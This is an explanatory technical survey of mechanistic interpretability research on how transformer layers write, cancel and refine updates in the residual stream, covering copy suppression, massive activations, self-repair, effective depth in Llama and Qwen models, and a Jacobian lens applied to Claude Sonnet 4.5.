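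Unlike the simple head above, L10H7 combines information from two positions. The prediction at "and" determines where the head attends, and the token "love" supplies the vector to subtract. If the predicted word does not occur earlier in the text, the head has no matching token to attend to.

Both steps are visible in the weights. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, a query made from a token's unembedding vector matched that token's own key better than any other key. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, when the head attended to a token, that token was among the ten whose scores it lowered most.

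To measure how much of L10H7's behaviour copy suppression explains, the researchers removed everything else the head does. They kept only the part of its output that lowers the score of the token it attends to, and only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the logit lens predicted most strongly. They replaced the rest with average values and calculated

$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{reduced}}}{D_{\text{removed}}}$$

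Here $D_{\text{reduced}}$ is the average KL divergence between the original predictions and those of the model with the reduced head. $D_{\text{removed}}$ is the same divergence when an average replaces the head's entire direct contribution. On a large collection of web text, the share was 76.9%. At that share, if removing the head changed the predictions by 0.100 on this measure, the reduced head would change them by 0.023.

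This is a share of the head's effect on predictions, not of the texts it acts on. The test also kept the head's attention weights for the selected tokens, so it doesn't fully explain how the head sets those weights. A stricter version, which limited the queries to unembedding vectors, recovered less of the effect. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say exactly when the head suppresses a word or how strongly.

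Copy suppression lowers the model's loss overall, but it can make a correct answer less likely. In sentences such as "John and Mary went shopping, and Mary gave the milk to", the right answer is a name from earlier in the sentence. L10H7 lowers that name's score, though not by enough to change the model's top prediction.

It is not clear why training produces such heads. They may reduce overconfidence, or correct earlier heads that copy too readily. They might also keep models that use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding from repeating the current token. That can't be the whole explanation, because McDougall and colleagues also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, which use separate matrices.

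### Neighbouring layers in larger models

In many larger models, removal starts in the next layer. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the updates of every pair of layers in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, the updates of neighbouring layers had an average cosine of about −0.2. If the two updates are equally long, the second removes about a fifth of the first. GPT-2 and Phi did not show this pattern. Where the effect appeared, it was strongest in the first two-thirds of the network, and updates from layers further apart were mostly at right angles or had a positive cosine.

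The researchers then scaled one layer's update up or down before it reached the next layer. The larger the update, the more strongly the next layer opposed it, and the relationship was almost linear. When they removed the update, the next layer often wrote some of it back, especially early in the network.

Patrawala and colleagues also calculated how a layer of Llama 3.1 8B responds to small changes along different directions. On their scale, −1 means complete removal, and the head in the earlier example would have a value of −0.8. For the directions in which the previous layer had written most, the values clustered around −1 and around 0.5, where the layer strengthens the direction. A layer therefore does not just shrink the whole previous update. However, the 50 directions they examined in each case may account for as little as 15% of that update's variance.

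The pattern develops during training, with no consistent sign of it in OLMo 7B at 5% of training but a clear appearance by 21%. The need for room does not easily explain the removal, because only one layer can use the content before it begins to be removed. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer writes several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. In the middle of a long number, for example, the candidates might be different orders of magnitude. The suggestion fits the finding that removals are more frequent at numbers, punctuation and line breaks, whose meaning depends heavily on the surrounding text, but the researchers did not test it directly.

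### Massive activations

Some models write a few very large values in early layers and cancel them in late ones. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found values of up to about 2,600 in hidden states of Llama 2 7B, where the median size of an entry was 0.2. These massive activations occur in two fixed entries of the hidden state, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appear in layer 2, stay almost constant until layer 30 and then shrink.

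Setting these values to zero where they first appeared reduced average accuracy on five benchmarks from 68.95% to 36.75%. Replacing them with their averages over other texts left it at 68.94%. The model therefore depends on the values, although they contain almost no information about the particular text.

Normalisation explains why constants can matter so much. Suppose two of the 4,096 entries in a token's hidden state are 2,500 and 1,500, and the rest are about 0.2. The root mean square is then about 46. With a gain of 1, the next sublayer receives about 55 and 33 in those two entries and 0.004 in the others. The other entries are now so small that the token's keys and values are nearly the same for every text. Later heads put much of their attention on such tokens, which researchers call attention sinks, and copy a nearly constant vector from them.

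Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that one or more late sublayers remove the large values by writing values of about the same size with the opposite sign. The table converts the paper's sublayer numbers to layer numbers.

| Model | Number of layers | Values written in layer | Values cancelled in layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 2 | 31 |
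| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 4 and 5 | 27 and 28 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 5 | 45 to 48 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 7 | 35 and 36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | 7 | 40 |

The cancellation has to be precise, since removing 99% of a value of 2,500 would still leave 25. These large values must be removed before the unembedding, probably because the final normalisation would otherwise shrink the rest of the hidden state, and the model would predict almost the same next token after the first full stop of any text.

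The gated MLPs in these models multiply two readings of their input. They can write such large values when both readings respond to the same direction, because doubling the input's component along that direction then makes the output four times as large. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, report that a single entry in the MLP's input controls whether a token develops massive activations.

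Trained models may rely on massive activations even though the architecture does not require them. In Llama 3 8B, removing what the first layer's MLP writes at the first token prevented attention sinks in all later layers, according to *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025). But when Mingjie Sun and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value for each head, it performed as well as the standard version without developing massive activations. Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that they could suppress either the massive activations or the sinks without worsening language modelling. The sinks may still be useful, since *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that completely removing them reduced performance, while moderately weakening them improved it.

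### How much of an ablated effect comes back

Removal by later layers also complicates ablation. Suppose one component raises a logit by 1, and a later component responds by lowering it by 0.7. Ablating the first also takes away what the second responds to, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call this anti-erasure. It is one form of self-repair, in which later parts of a model make up for some of an ablated component's effect. They measure it as

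$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the component's own direct contribution to the logit. In this example, self-repair is −0.3 − (−1), or 0.7.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated each attention and MLP sublayer separately in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. For attention sublayers in the middle of the network, later components restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some of this recovery came from a later attention sublayer that contributed more after the ablation. The rest came from late MLPs that normally lower the score of the most likely token and now lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, so dropout cannot explain this result, although it had earlier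 been suggested as the reason models learn to repair themselves.

How to interpret an ablation depends on which of the two responses occurs. If a later MLP erases most of what a component wrote, the component's net contribution is small, and the ablation measures it correctly. If a backup takes over only after the ablation, the component may have produced the full effect in the intact model.

GPT-2 Small shows both responses. In the sentences about John and Mary, three heads copy the correct name. When McDougall and colleagues ablated all three, L10H7 and another suppressing head had less to suppress, and their weaker suppression accounted for 39% of the self-repair. Other heads, called backup heads, attended more to the correct name and began to copy it.

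Backup heads are easy to miss if researchers ablate only one head at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested whether ranking the heads could identify eight known backups. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranking heads by their importance in the intact model scored 0.60. Ranking them by how much their importance grew after the three main heads were removed scored 0.94. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that the suppressing heads in Pythia-410M responded gradually, with suppression falling towards zero as the researchers removed, one by one, ten heads that retrieve information from the context.

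### Normalisation and the dispute over self-repair

Some self-repair happens without any later head or MLP changing what it writes. If an ablation makes the final hidden state shorter, the last normalisation divides by a smaller number and so increases all the remaining contributions. With $S$ and $S'$ for the divisor before and after the ablation, Rushing and Nanda write the change as

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

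Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, and the ablated head contributed 0.5 of it. If the divisor falls by about 2%, so that $S/S' = 1.02$, the first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no other component's output has changed.

Rushing and Nanda estimate normalisation's contribution to self-repair at around 30%. They describe this figure in one place as a share of the ablated head's direct effect and in another as an upper figure for normalisation's average share of self-repair, and they treat it as a rough indication. Self-repair also varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the effect of the ablated head. They concluded that a single mechanism was unlikely to explain it.

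Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that there is one. In their view, later components always oppose the signal in proportion to its strength, and an ablation merely releases this opposition. They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that had to judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the effect on the judgement. The researchers changed the signal from these neurons in steps, from its normal value ($\lambda = 1$) through a neutral value (0) to the value for the opposite answer (−1). They then measured the contribution $E$ of individual neurons and other directions in later layers, and fitted

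$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

A negative $\gamma$ means a component opposes the signal. Of 81 directions, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ also predicted the contributions at two values in between reasonably well. A component that switched on only below some threshold would have produced a bend.

But a backup component could also produce a straight line. If own = 2 and $\gamma$ = −2, the component contributes nothing in the intact model and 2 when the signal is neutral, so in an ablation study it would look like an idle component taking over. The high share of negative slopes may not hold for other components, because Ahmad and colleagues chose directions whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood.

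Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the responses they checked to normalisation, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two figures are hard to compare because the experiments differed. Rushing and Nanda replaced a head's whole output with its output on unrelated text, which can change the length of the hidden state considerably. Ahmad and colleagues changed only one or two neurons, and in most of their tests kept them within the range of two nearly identical statements, so the length probably changed much less.

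## How much the later layers of Llama 3.1 70B contribute

A pre-norm transformer doesn't keep the running sum at a standard size, so the hidden state tends to get longer as layers add to it. An update of a given length then changes a late hidden state less than an early one. Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, has 80 layers and adds 160 updates to each token's vector. Csordás and colleagues used it as their main case to study whether the later layers of large models still build on earlier results.

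### Why late updates count for less

Take $n$ updates $u_1, \dots, u_n$, each of length 1. The squared length of their sum is

$$\lVert h_n \rVert^2 = \sum_{i} \lVert u_i \rVert^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} u_i \cdot u_j$$

The first sum equals $n$. If the updates are uncorrelated, the products in the second sum average zero, so the hidden state has a length of about $\sqrt{n}$, as in the earlier calculation for normalised residual blocks. The next update is then $1/\sqrt{n}$ times as long as the state, which is a half after 4 terms and a tenth after 100. If the new update is at right angles to the state, it turns the state by 27 degrees after 4 terms and by 6 degrees after 100. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives the same derivation and adds that a layer would need an output of length $\sqrt{n}$ to overwrite the first $n$ updates.

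*Transformers Get Stable* (2024) reports that real updates are correlated with the state. This correlation changes how fast the state grows. An update of length 1 that has a cosine of $c$ with the state $h$ raises the squared length by $1 + 2c\lVert h \rVert$ instead of 1. For a state of length 10 and a cosine of 0.1, the increase is 3. With a cosine of −0.1, growth stops once the state reaches a length of 5, where $1 + 2c\lVert h \rVert$ equals 0.

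Training can offset the growth by giving later layers larger weights, which lengthen their updates. Csordás and colleagues point out that weight decay counteracts this by penalising large weights. The updates would also have to grow very fast. If each of 160 uncorrelated updates were a fifth of the state's length, the state would be 23 times longer by the end. With updates half the state's length, it would be about 57 million times longer. *Learning in Compact Spaces* suggests that models get longer updates mainly by increasing the learned gain in the normalisation, which enlarges the input to a sublayer without enlarging its weight matrices.

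### A drop at the middle of the network

Csordás and colleagues ran most of their tests on ten random maths word problems from GSM8K, because skipping or reordering layers hurts performance on maths most. They repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B and 405B and on three Qwen 3 models.

They first divided the length of each update by the length of the state the layer adds it to. In Llama 3.1 70B this ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle, especially for attention, and rose again in the last few layers.

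The growth of the state alone does not explain this pattern. If the updates were uncorrelated and of equal size, the ratio would fall steeply over the first few layers and then slowly, from 11% halfway through the network to 8% at the end. In the trained model, the ratio instead stays up for 40 layers and then falls, so training must have given the two halves of the network different roles.

The cosine between each layer's update and the state also changed near the middle. It was about zero in the first layer and mostly positive in the next few. For the rest of the first half it was mostly negative, which fits the finding that neighbouring layers partly remove each other's output. After that it stayed positive. Since normalisation removes the part of an update that only lengthens the state, the later updates change the input to the following layers even less than their length suggests.

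The Qwen 3 models followed this pattern less closely. Their later updates kept more of their relative size, especially in Qwen 3 14B. Qwen 3 32B was the clearest exception, because its early layers contributed less than its late ones.

### Skipping a layer and watching the others

The size of an update is only an indirect sign of its importance, so the researchers also skipped layers. They ran a prompt normally, ran it again without layer $s$, and compared the update $u_l$ that a later layer $l$ wrote in the two runs:

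$$\frac{\lVert u_l - \bar u_l \rVert}{\lVert u_l \rVert}$$

Here $\bar u_l$ is the update when layer $s$ is skipped. If a later layer normally writes (0, 2, 0, 0) but writes (0, 1, 0, 0) when layer $s$ is skipped, the change is 0.5. For each pair of layers, they kept the largest value over all tokens and prompts, in case some layers matter only occasionally.

Skipping a layer in the first half changed the later updates strongly, while skipping one in the second half changed them little. Because the measure is the largest change found anywhere, the low values in the second half are good evidence that the late layers depended little on one another on these ten problems. The high values in the first half are less informative, since one unusual token can produce them.

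Skipping a late layer still changed the output probabilities at the current token about as much as skipping an early layer did. This figure is a maximum too, so it shows that each late layer can strongly affect the prediction for some token, but not that it does so for most tokens. The two results suggest that late layers write mainly along directions that the unembedding reads but later layers mostly do not. If so, the late layers contribute to the prediction in parallel, which agrees with the finding that late layers can run in a different order with little harm to a model's performance.

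Skipping a layer affected future tokens even less. The researchers picked a position in the text, skipped one layer at that position and all earlier positions, and measured what changed at later positions. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had almost no effect there, except for a few layers at the very top. Training the model to follow instructions somewhat increased the effect of all layers, but the difference between the halves remained.

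Some of this contrast is unavoidable. What layer 70 writes can reach later tokens only through attention in layers 71 to 80, whereas layer 10 has 70 layers above it that can pass its results on. If the text stays the same, the final layer can't affect the processing of later tokens. But a layer just past the middle still has almost 40 layers above it, and the model makes little use of them to pass that layer's results to later tokens.

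The logit lens's predictions began moving quickly towards the model's final output at about the layer where the effect on future tokens faded. Csordás and colleagues concluded that the second half of the network refines the probabilities for the next token and computes few results that other layers reuse.

### The boundary depends on the measure

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* quantified these observations for Qwen2.5 models using three points in the network. The first is where the average cosine turns positive. The other two come from the logit lens. One is where the KL divergence from the final output falls below half its maximum, and the other is where the five most likely tokens first overlap with the final five by more than 0.3. The table gives these points as shares of the network's depth for instruction-tuned models on GSM8K.

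| Model | Layers | Cosine turns positive | Divergence halves | Top five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28 | 75% | 82% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 75% | 93% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 69% | 88% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64 | 73% | 92% | 95% |

The last 17 layers of the 32-billion-parameter model count as refinement when measured by the cosine, but only the last three do when measured by the overlap of likely tokens. Many of the predictions can also be read much earlier with a trained lens than with the logit lens. The evidence that half the layers only refine the output therefore comes mainly from the skipping experiments, since the readouts alone could support a much smaller share.

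The shares hardly changed with model size, so a deeper model has more layers on both sides of the boundary. They were also similar in models that DeepSeek trained to write long chains of reasoning. Those models probably do better because they produce more tokens, each of which takes another pass through the network, rather than because they use more layers for each token.

### Harder problems and longer chains

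Since a step that needs an earlier result has to run in a later layer, harder problems should make more use of late layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance $e_l$:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

A layer's importance is the effect that skipping it has on future tokens. If only layers 10 and 30 matter, the score is 20 when they matter equally and 15 when layer 10 matters three times as much.

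They computed the score on two datasets. MATH grades its problems by difficulty, and MQuAKE contains questions that chain together a known number of facts. With 20 examples at each level, the score did not rise with difficulty or the number of facts.

They also tested individual prompts on Llama 3.1 8B. They replaced the hidden state of one token at one layer at a time with an average one and checked whether the answer changed. This shows up to which layer the answer still depends on that token's hidden state. If the model worked through a calculation in order, the numbers for the last step should matter until a later layer than those for the first. Instead, all the numbers mattered about equally until the middle of the network and then stopped mattering. The result was less clear for a question that combined two facts, but the second half of the network still showed no sign of further steps.

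These tests do not contradict the experiments on two-hop questions, which found that models combine facts in sequence, because both hops can take place in the first half of the network. The depth score also leaves out what late layers do for the current token, and it averages over many tokens in each answer, as the measures used on Qwen2.5 do.

### Comparing a shallow and a deep model

A deeper model could use its extra layers for computations that a shallower one doesn't do, or it could divide the same work into smaller steps. To find out which, Csordás and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, with Qwen2.5 14B, which has 48. They fitted 1,344 linear maps, one for each pair of layers across the two models, to predict the large model's hidden state from the small model's. They measured the error as a share of the length of the large model's hidden state.

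Layers at the same relative depth in the two models predicted each other best. Layer 14 of the small model, for instance, would correspond to about layer 24 of the large one. Csordás and colleagues took this as evidence that the large model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers. If it did something new in its extra layers, the hidden states there should be hard to predict from any layer of the small model.

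The evidence is thin, however. It comes from a single pair of models, because fitting the maps took 80 days on one graphics processor. The error measure is also insensitive to small additions. The hidden states of neighbouring layers point in almost the same direction, so a new result that adds a short vector to a long state would hardly raise the error. The maps show that most of the state develops in parallel in the two models, but the models could still differ importantly in a few directions.

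Deeper models do generally perform better. Among 132 base models on a public leaderboard, depth predicted the score even after the researchers controlled for width. Smaller steps at each layer may make the predictions more accurate, or deeper models may tend to be trained on more data and with better methods, which the researchers did not control for.

### Signs of adaptive depth in family stories

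In April 2026 Curth and colleagues returned to the question of whether models use more layers for harder problems. They used a task whose difficulty they could set exactly and whose answer is a single token: inferring a family relationship from a short story. In the simplest stories, Michael has a son named John, John has a sister named Elizabeth, and the model has to complete "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". Longer stories link up to ten relations. There were 14 possible answers and 100 test stories for each length. The models ranged from GPT-2 with 117 million parameters to Phi-4 with 14 billion.

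In the logit-lens readouts, some larger models reached plausible answers earlier for short stories. The researchers also used activation patching to see how information moved between tokens. They changed one relation in a story, for example from "brother" to "father", and copied hidden states from the original story into the changed one, one token and layer at a time. If copying the state at the changed word restores the original answer, the information has not yet moved to other tokens, or the last token still gets it from that word. If copying the state at the last token restores the answer, the information has arrived there.

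In longer stories, information left the changed word in earlier layers. On average it also began to reach the last token earlier, but not in stories with more varied relations. Each setting used at most 30 stories, because every story needs a separate run for each token and layer.

A model that starts combining the relations earlier has more layers left to finish. The depth score would not measure this use of more depth, because it rises only when importance shifts to later layers. The score could even fall if a model handles a hard problem by starting sooner. The two studies' results are therefore easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest.

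They agree directly on several points. When Curth and colleagues measured the size and direction of the updates on their own task, later updates were smaller in most pre-trained models. The updates were nearly at right angles to the state in the middle layers, then became more similar to it in direction, with Phi-1 the main exception. Both measures differed only slightly and inconsistently between short and long stories, much as in the work on Qwen2.5.

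Training on the task itself made the differences clearer. Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, either adjusting all the weights or applying LoRA to the attention sublayers alone. With all weights adjusted, the answers to harder stories formed in later layers, especially in the larger models. With LoRA, the answers formed at about the same depth for every story length, although the models used more layers to move information between tokens in longer stories.

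Adjusting all the weights raised the perplexity of GPT-2 Large on ordinary Wikipedia text from 15.6 to more than 1,000, compared with 15.7 after LoRA training. The fully fine-tuned models also did worse on stories with 11 to 15 relations, longer than any they had seen, while the LoRA models kept their accuracy. Curth and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned to use all its layers for the training stories has none left for longer ones. They also think that the need to handle ordinary language limits which layers a model can use for a hard problem.

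Csordás and colleagues had seen much less change when they trained Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic. Late layers became more influential, but only for the last one or two tokens before the answer. The researchers too adjusted all the weights, but at a tenth of the learning rate, so their model may have stayed closer to its original behaviour.

### Scaling the normalisation by depth

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, attribute the weakness of late layers to pre-norm. Once the state is much longer than the updates, the residual connection carries a small change in a layer's input past the layer, and the update hardly alters it. The layer then behaves nearly like an identity mapping. In their analysis, the variance of the state can grow exponentially with depth, much faster than it would with uncorrelated updates of equal size.

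Their remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the normalised input of layer $l$ by a fixed factor:

$$\mathrm{Norm}_{\text{scaled}}(h_l) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{l}}\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)$$

Sublayers in layer 64 thus receive an input one-eighth as large as usual. The scaling is meant to strengthen late layers, but if a sublayer's output were proportional to its input, the late updates would become even smaller relative to the state. With one update per layer, the 100th update would be about 4% as long as the state, compared with 10% without the scaling. Any benefit must therefore come from what the network learns during training.

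After training, the scaled models differed from ordinary ones in the intended direction. The variance in the last layer reached about 175 in an ordinary model and 25 in a scaled one. With scaling, removing late layers from a 130-million-parameter model did more damage, and the hidden states of neighbouring layers differed more from each other.

The scaling also lowered the loss at every model size that Wenfang Sun and colleagues tested. The table compares some of their results with a later independent test in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2025). The losses in the first two rows are the natural logarithms of perplexities.

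| Study | Parameters | Training tokens per parameter | Loss with pre-norm | Loss with scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenfang Sun and colleagues | 130 million | 17 | 3.29 | 3.25 |
| Wenfang Sun and colleagues | 1 billion | 9 | 2.83 | 2.75 |
| Wenfang Sun and colleagues | 7 billion | 3 | 2.69 | 2.50 |
| Kapl and colleagues | 360 million | 556 | 2.18 | 2.16 |
| Kapl and colleagues | 1.7 billion | 235 | 1.96 | 1.97 |

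The model with the least training for its size gained the most, and the models trained for much longer gained almost nothing. The scaling may mainly help models that are far from fully trained, although the two studies also used different data and settings. With the scaling, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on maths word problems fell from 13.75% to 11.0%, while its score on a set of artificial reasoning tasks rose from 34.84% to 44.38%.

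More surprisingly, the scaling did not increase the use of late layers in this test. The scaled models had a lower depth score than ordinary ones, and their predictions approached the final output in earlier layers. This fits the calculation of relative sizes but contradicts the explanation for why the method works.

*LayerRoPE* compared several designs at up to 512 layers and found that models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while ordinary pre-norm models improved up to 256 layers and got worse at 512. The paper promotes its own alternative, but it reports tuning the learning rate separately for each design. If the result holds, late layers still lower the loss in ordinary pre-norm models much deeper than Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers.

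### An artefact of training or a sensible division of labour

The late layers' updates could be small as a side effect of pre-norm, or because the last layers do a job that needs only small updates. Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for the first explanation in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*. They trained models that differed only in their number of layers, then replaced each layer with the linear function that best imitated it. They counted a layer as effective if replacing it raised the loss by more than 10%.

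All 12 layers of the shallowest model were effective by the paper's count, compared with 18 of the 32 in the deepest. (The paper is inconsistent, because it also reports 75% for the 12-layer model on the same measure, which is only nine layers.) The 20 extra layers added at least six effective ones, and perplexity fell only from 13.72 to 13.47. However, a layer that fails this test may still make a useful linear change, and the 10% threshold ignores the small improvements that refinement would produce.

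Muhtar and colleagues also found that stronger weight decay reduced the variance of the final state and made more layers effective. This seems to conflict with the point that weight decay stops late layers from compensating for the growing state, but both effects are possible because weight decay also shortens the early updates, which slows the growth. Shortening every update by the same factor would leave their relative sizes unchanged, so the net effect depends on which layers' updates it shortens most.

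Kapl and colleagues provide the best evidence that pre-norm alone does not determine how a model uses its late layers. They started with models that had only a few layers and, during training, inserted copies of middle layers in blocks of four. The finished models had the same pre-norm design as an ordinary 24-layer model. On a task that required tracking the values of variables, the ordinary model had nearly reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models improved up to the last layer. The grown models also had higher depth scores.

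The grown models had nearly the same loss on ordinary text as the 1.7-billion-parameter baseline, between 1.96 and 1.97. On maths word problems, one method of growing the network raised accuracy from 13.75% to 16.07%, and another raised it to 18.59%. Next-token training therefore does little to favour one use of the late layers over the other, even though the difference matters for reasoning.

It also makes sense for late layers to refine the current prediction, because only the few layers above them can pass their results to other tokens. The loss rewards accurate probabilities for every possible next token, not just the right top choice. Csordás and colleagues still consider it wasteful to use half the network for this, because only the few most likely tokens matter when people use a finished model. But their experiments show that skipping a late layer can change the output considerably.

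How useful the refinement is depends on the task. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) removed layers and found that the shallow ones mattered most for measures based on the probability the model assigns to given text, while the middle and deep ones were essential for reasoning and for writing answers. However, *Write Back the Δ* (2026) cites evidence that the last layers can push predictions towards generic wording, so reading the prediction from an earlier layer sometimes gives a better answer. Curth and colleagues saw an extreme case in Phi-4-Reasoning, whose accuracy on the longest stories reached 50% in the middle layers and dropped to 10% at the output. They attribute part of the drop to prompts that lacked the format used in the model's training.

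The pattern also appears in models that aren't trained to predict the next word, so an explanation based only on next-word prediction would be too narrow. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) examined 26 protein models, some of which learn by filling in masked positions or removing noise, and found that a subset of layers did most of the important computation while the rest made small refinements.

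On balance, the growing hidden state makes it harder for late layers to change it much, but it doesn't force them to stop building on one another. The abrupt change in Llama 3.1 70B and the success of the grown models both suggest that training is the other cause. So small updates alone are weak evidence that a layer is wasted.

### Reusing layers in MoEUT

A Universal Transformer applies the same layers repeatedly, as the looped model in the two-hop experiments did, so a skill learned for an early step is also available for a later one. MoEUT combines this with a mixture of experts, in which each token uses only a few of many small subnetworks. The grown models come close to reusing layers, because their copied layers start out identical and keep playing similar roles in each block.

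Csordás and colleagues trained 244-million-parameter versions of MoEUT and a standard transformer from scratch on arithmetic problems. They trained one model of each design to predict both the question and the answer, and another with only errors in the answer counting toward the loss. They wanted to test whether predicting the uncertain wording of questions takes up layers that the models could otherwise use for calculation.

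They then replaced hidden states with averages on four example problems, as they had for Llama. The standard model used little of its second half when it had to predict the questions, but considerably more layers when it had to predict only the answers. MoEUT used more of its layers in both cases. In all the models trained from scratch, later steps of a calculation tended to extend into later layers, a pattern they had not found in most Llama examples.

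The table shows accuracy on multiplication and division problems longer than those in training.

| Model | Trained on questions and answers | Trained on answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 41% | 48% |
| MoEUT | 36% | 63% |

MoEUT was clearly better than the standard model when trained only on answers. When it also had to predict the questions, it was less accurate than the standard model even though it used more of its layers, so using more layers did not by itself improve its arithmetic. Csordás and colleagues judged depth use by inspecting a handful of examples, and they describe this part of their work as exploratory. Their experiments do show that both the architecture and the training objective can change how many layers a small model uses, which measurements on finished models such as Llama cannot establish.

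## What Claude's middle layers hold

The experiments on Llama 3.1 70B suggested that later layers reuse few of the results computed in the second half of the network. In July 2026, Anthropic published experiments on its Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Wes Gurnee and colleagues found intermediate results well past the middle of the network, in layers where those results still affected the answer. They developed the Jacobian lens, which turns a hidden state from a middle layer into a list of words, and then changed the hidden states to test whether the model depended on what the lens showed.

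Most of the results concern Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper gives depth as a percentage, so layer 38 lies 38% of the way through the network. The researchers sampled 25 evenly spaced layers, so they could locate a boundary only to within about four percentage points.

### Building the Jacobian lens

Unlike the logit lens, the Jacobian lens takes the later layers into account, by measuring how they respond to a change. Suppose a researcher adds a small vector $\delta$ to the hidden state $h_{l,t}$ of token $t$ at layer $l$. The later layers then compute their updates from slightly different states, and attention carries some of the difference to later tokens. To a first approximation, the final hidden state at the same or a later token $t'$ changes by

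$$\Delta h_{L,t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\,\delta$$

The fraction stands for a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian. If the number in its second row and fifth column is 0.3, raising the fifth entry of the middle state by 0.01 raises the second entry of the final state by about 0.003.

Every text has its own Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over the positions of the changed token, over the same and all later positions, and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

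$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right]$$

This gives one matrix per layer. To read a hidden state, they multiply it by this matrix and apply the model's own normalisation and unembedding:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_l h_l)\bigr)$$

The running sum shows how this relates to the logit lens. For the same token ($t' = t$), the Jacobian is

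$$I + \frac{\partial}{\partial h_l}\sum_{k=l}^{L-1}(a_k + m_k)$$

The identity matrix $I$ comes from the residual connection, which carries the change to the end unaltered, like the 1 in the gradient of a residual network. The second term is how the later layers' updates respond to the change. Setting $J_l = I$ drops that response and all effects on later tokens, leaving $W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)$, the logit lens.

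The averaging separates what a direction generally leads the model to output from its effect in one prompt. For example, in the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", strengthening a "spider" direction should mainly raise the score of "8", while in most other texts it should raise the score of "spider". If it raises "8" by 5 in one prompt out of 1,000 and "spider" by 0.5 in the other 999, the average effect is 0.005 for "8" and about 0.5 for "spider", so the lens labels the direction "spider".

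Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate step that appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. The Jacobian lens recovered these steps more reliably than the logit lens and the tuned lens on every set, though its lead over the logit lens was small on two of them. On one prompt, where the intermediate step was "Mars" and the answer was "red", the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increased. The logit lens gave meaningless fragments below layer 58, and the tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards. However, the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token.

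### The J-space

The rows of the matrix $W_U J_l$ are the lens vectors, one for each token in the vocabulary. The product $v_w \cdot h$ of token $w$'s lens vector and the hidden state measures how strongly the state points towards that token. There are more tokens than dimensions, so weighted sums of lens vectors can usually produce any hidden state in many different ways. We therefore learn nothing about a state from being able to write it as such a sum.

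The definition of the J-space avoids this by limiting the number of vectors. It contains all vectors of the form

$$\sum_{w \in S} c_w v_w, \qquad c_w \ge 0, \quad |S| \le k$$

where $S$ is a set of at most $k$ tokens. The researchers usually set $k$ to 25 or less. The J-space part of a hidden state is the closest vector of this form, which they find approximately with a search algorithm, and the rest of the state is the remainder. The J-space is not a subspace of the kind that a single attention head reads. If two of its vectors each use 25 different words, their sum needs 50 and will generally lie outside it.

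In the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, about 25 lens vectors were active at a typical token. Together they explained at most 10 percentage points more of the hidden states' variance than an equal number of random vectors did. Most of the hidden state's content is therefore outside the J-space.

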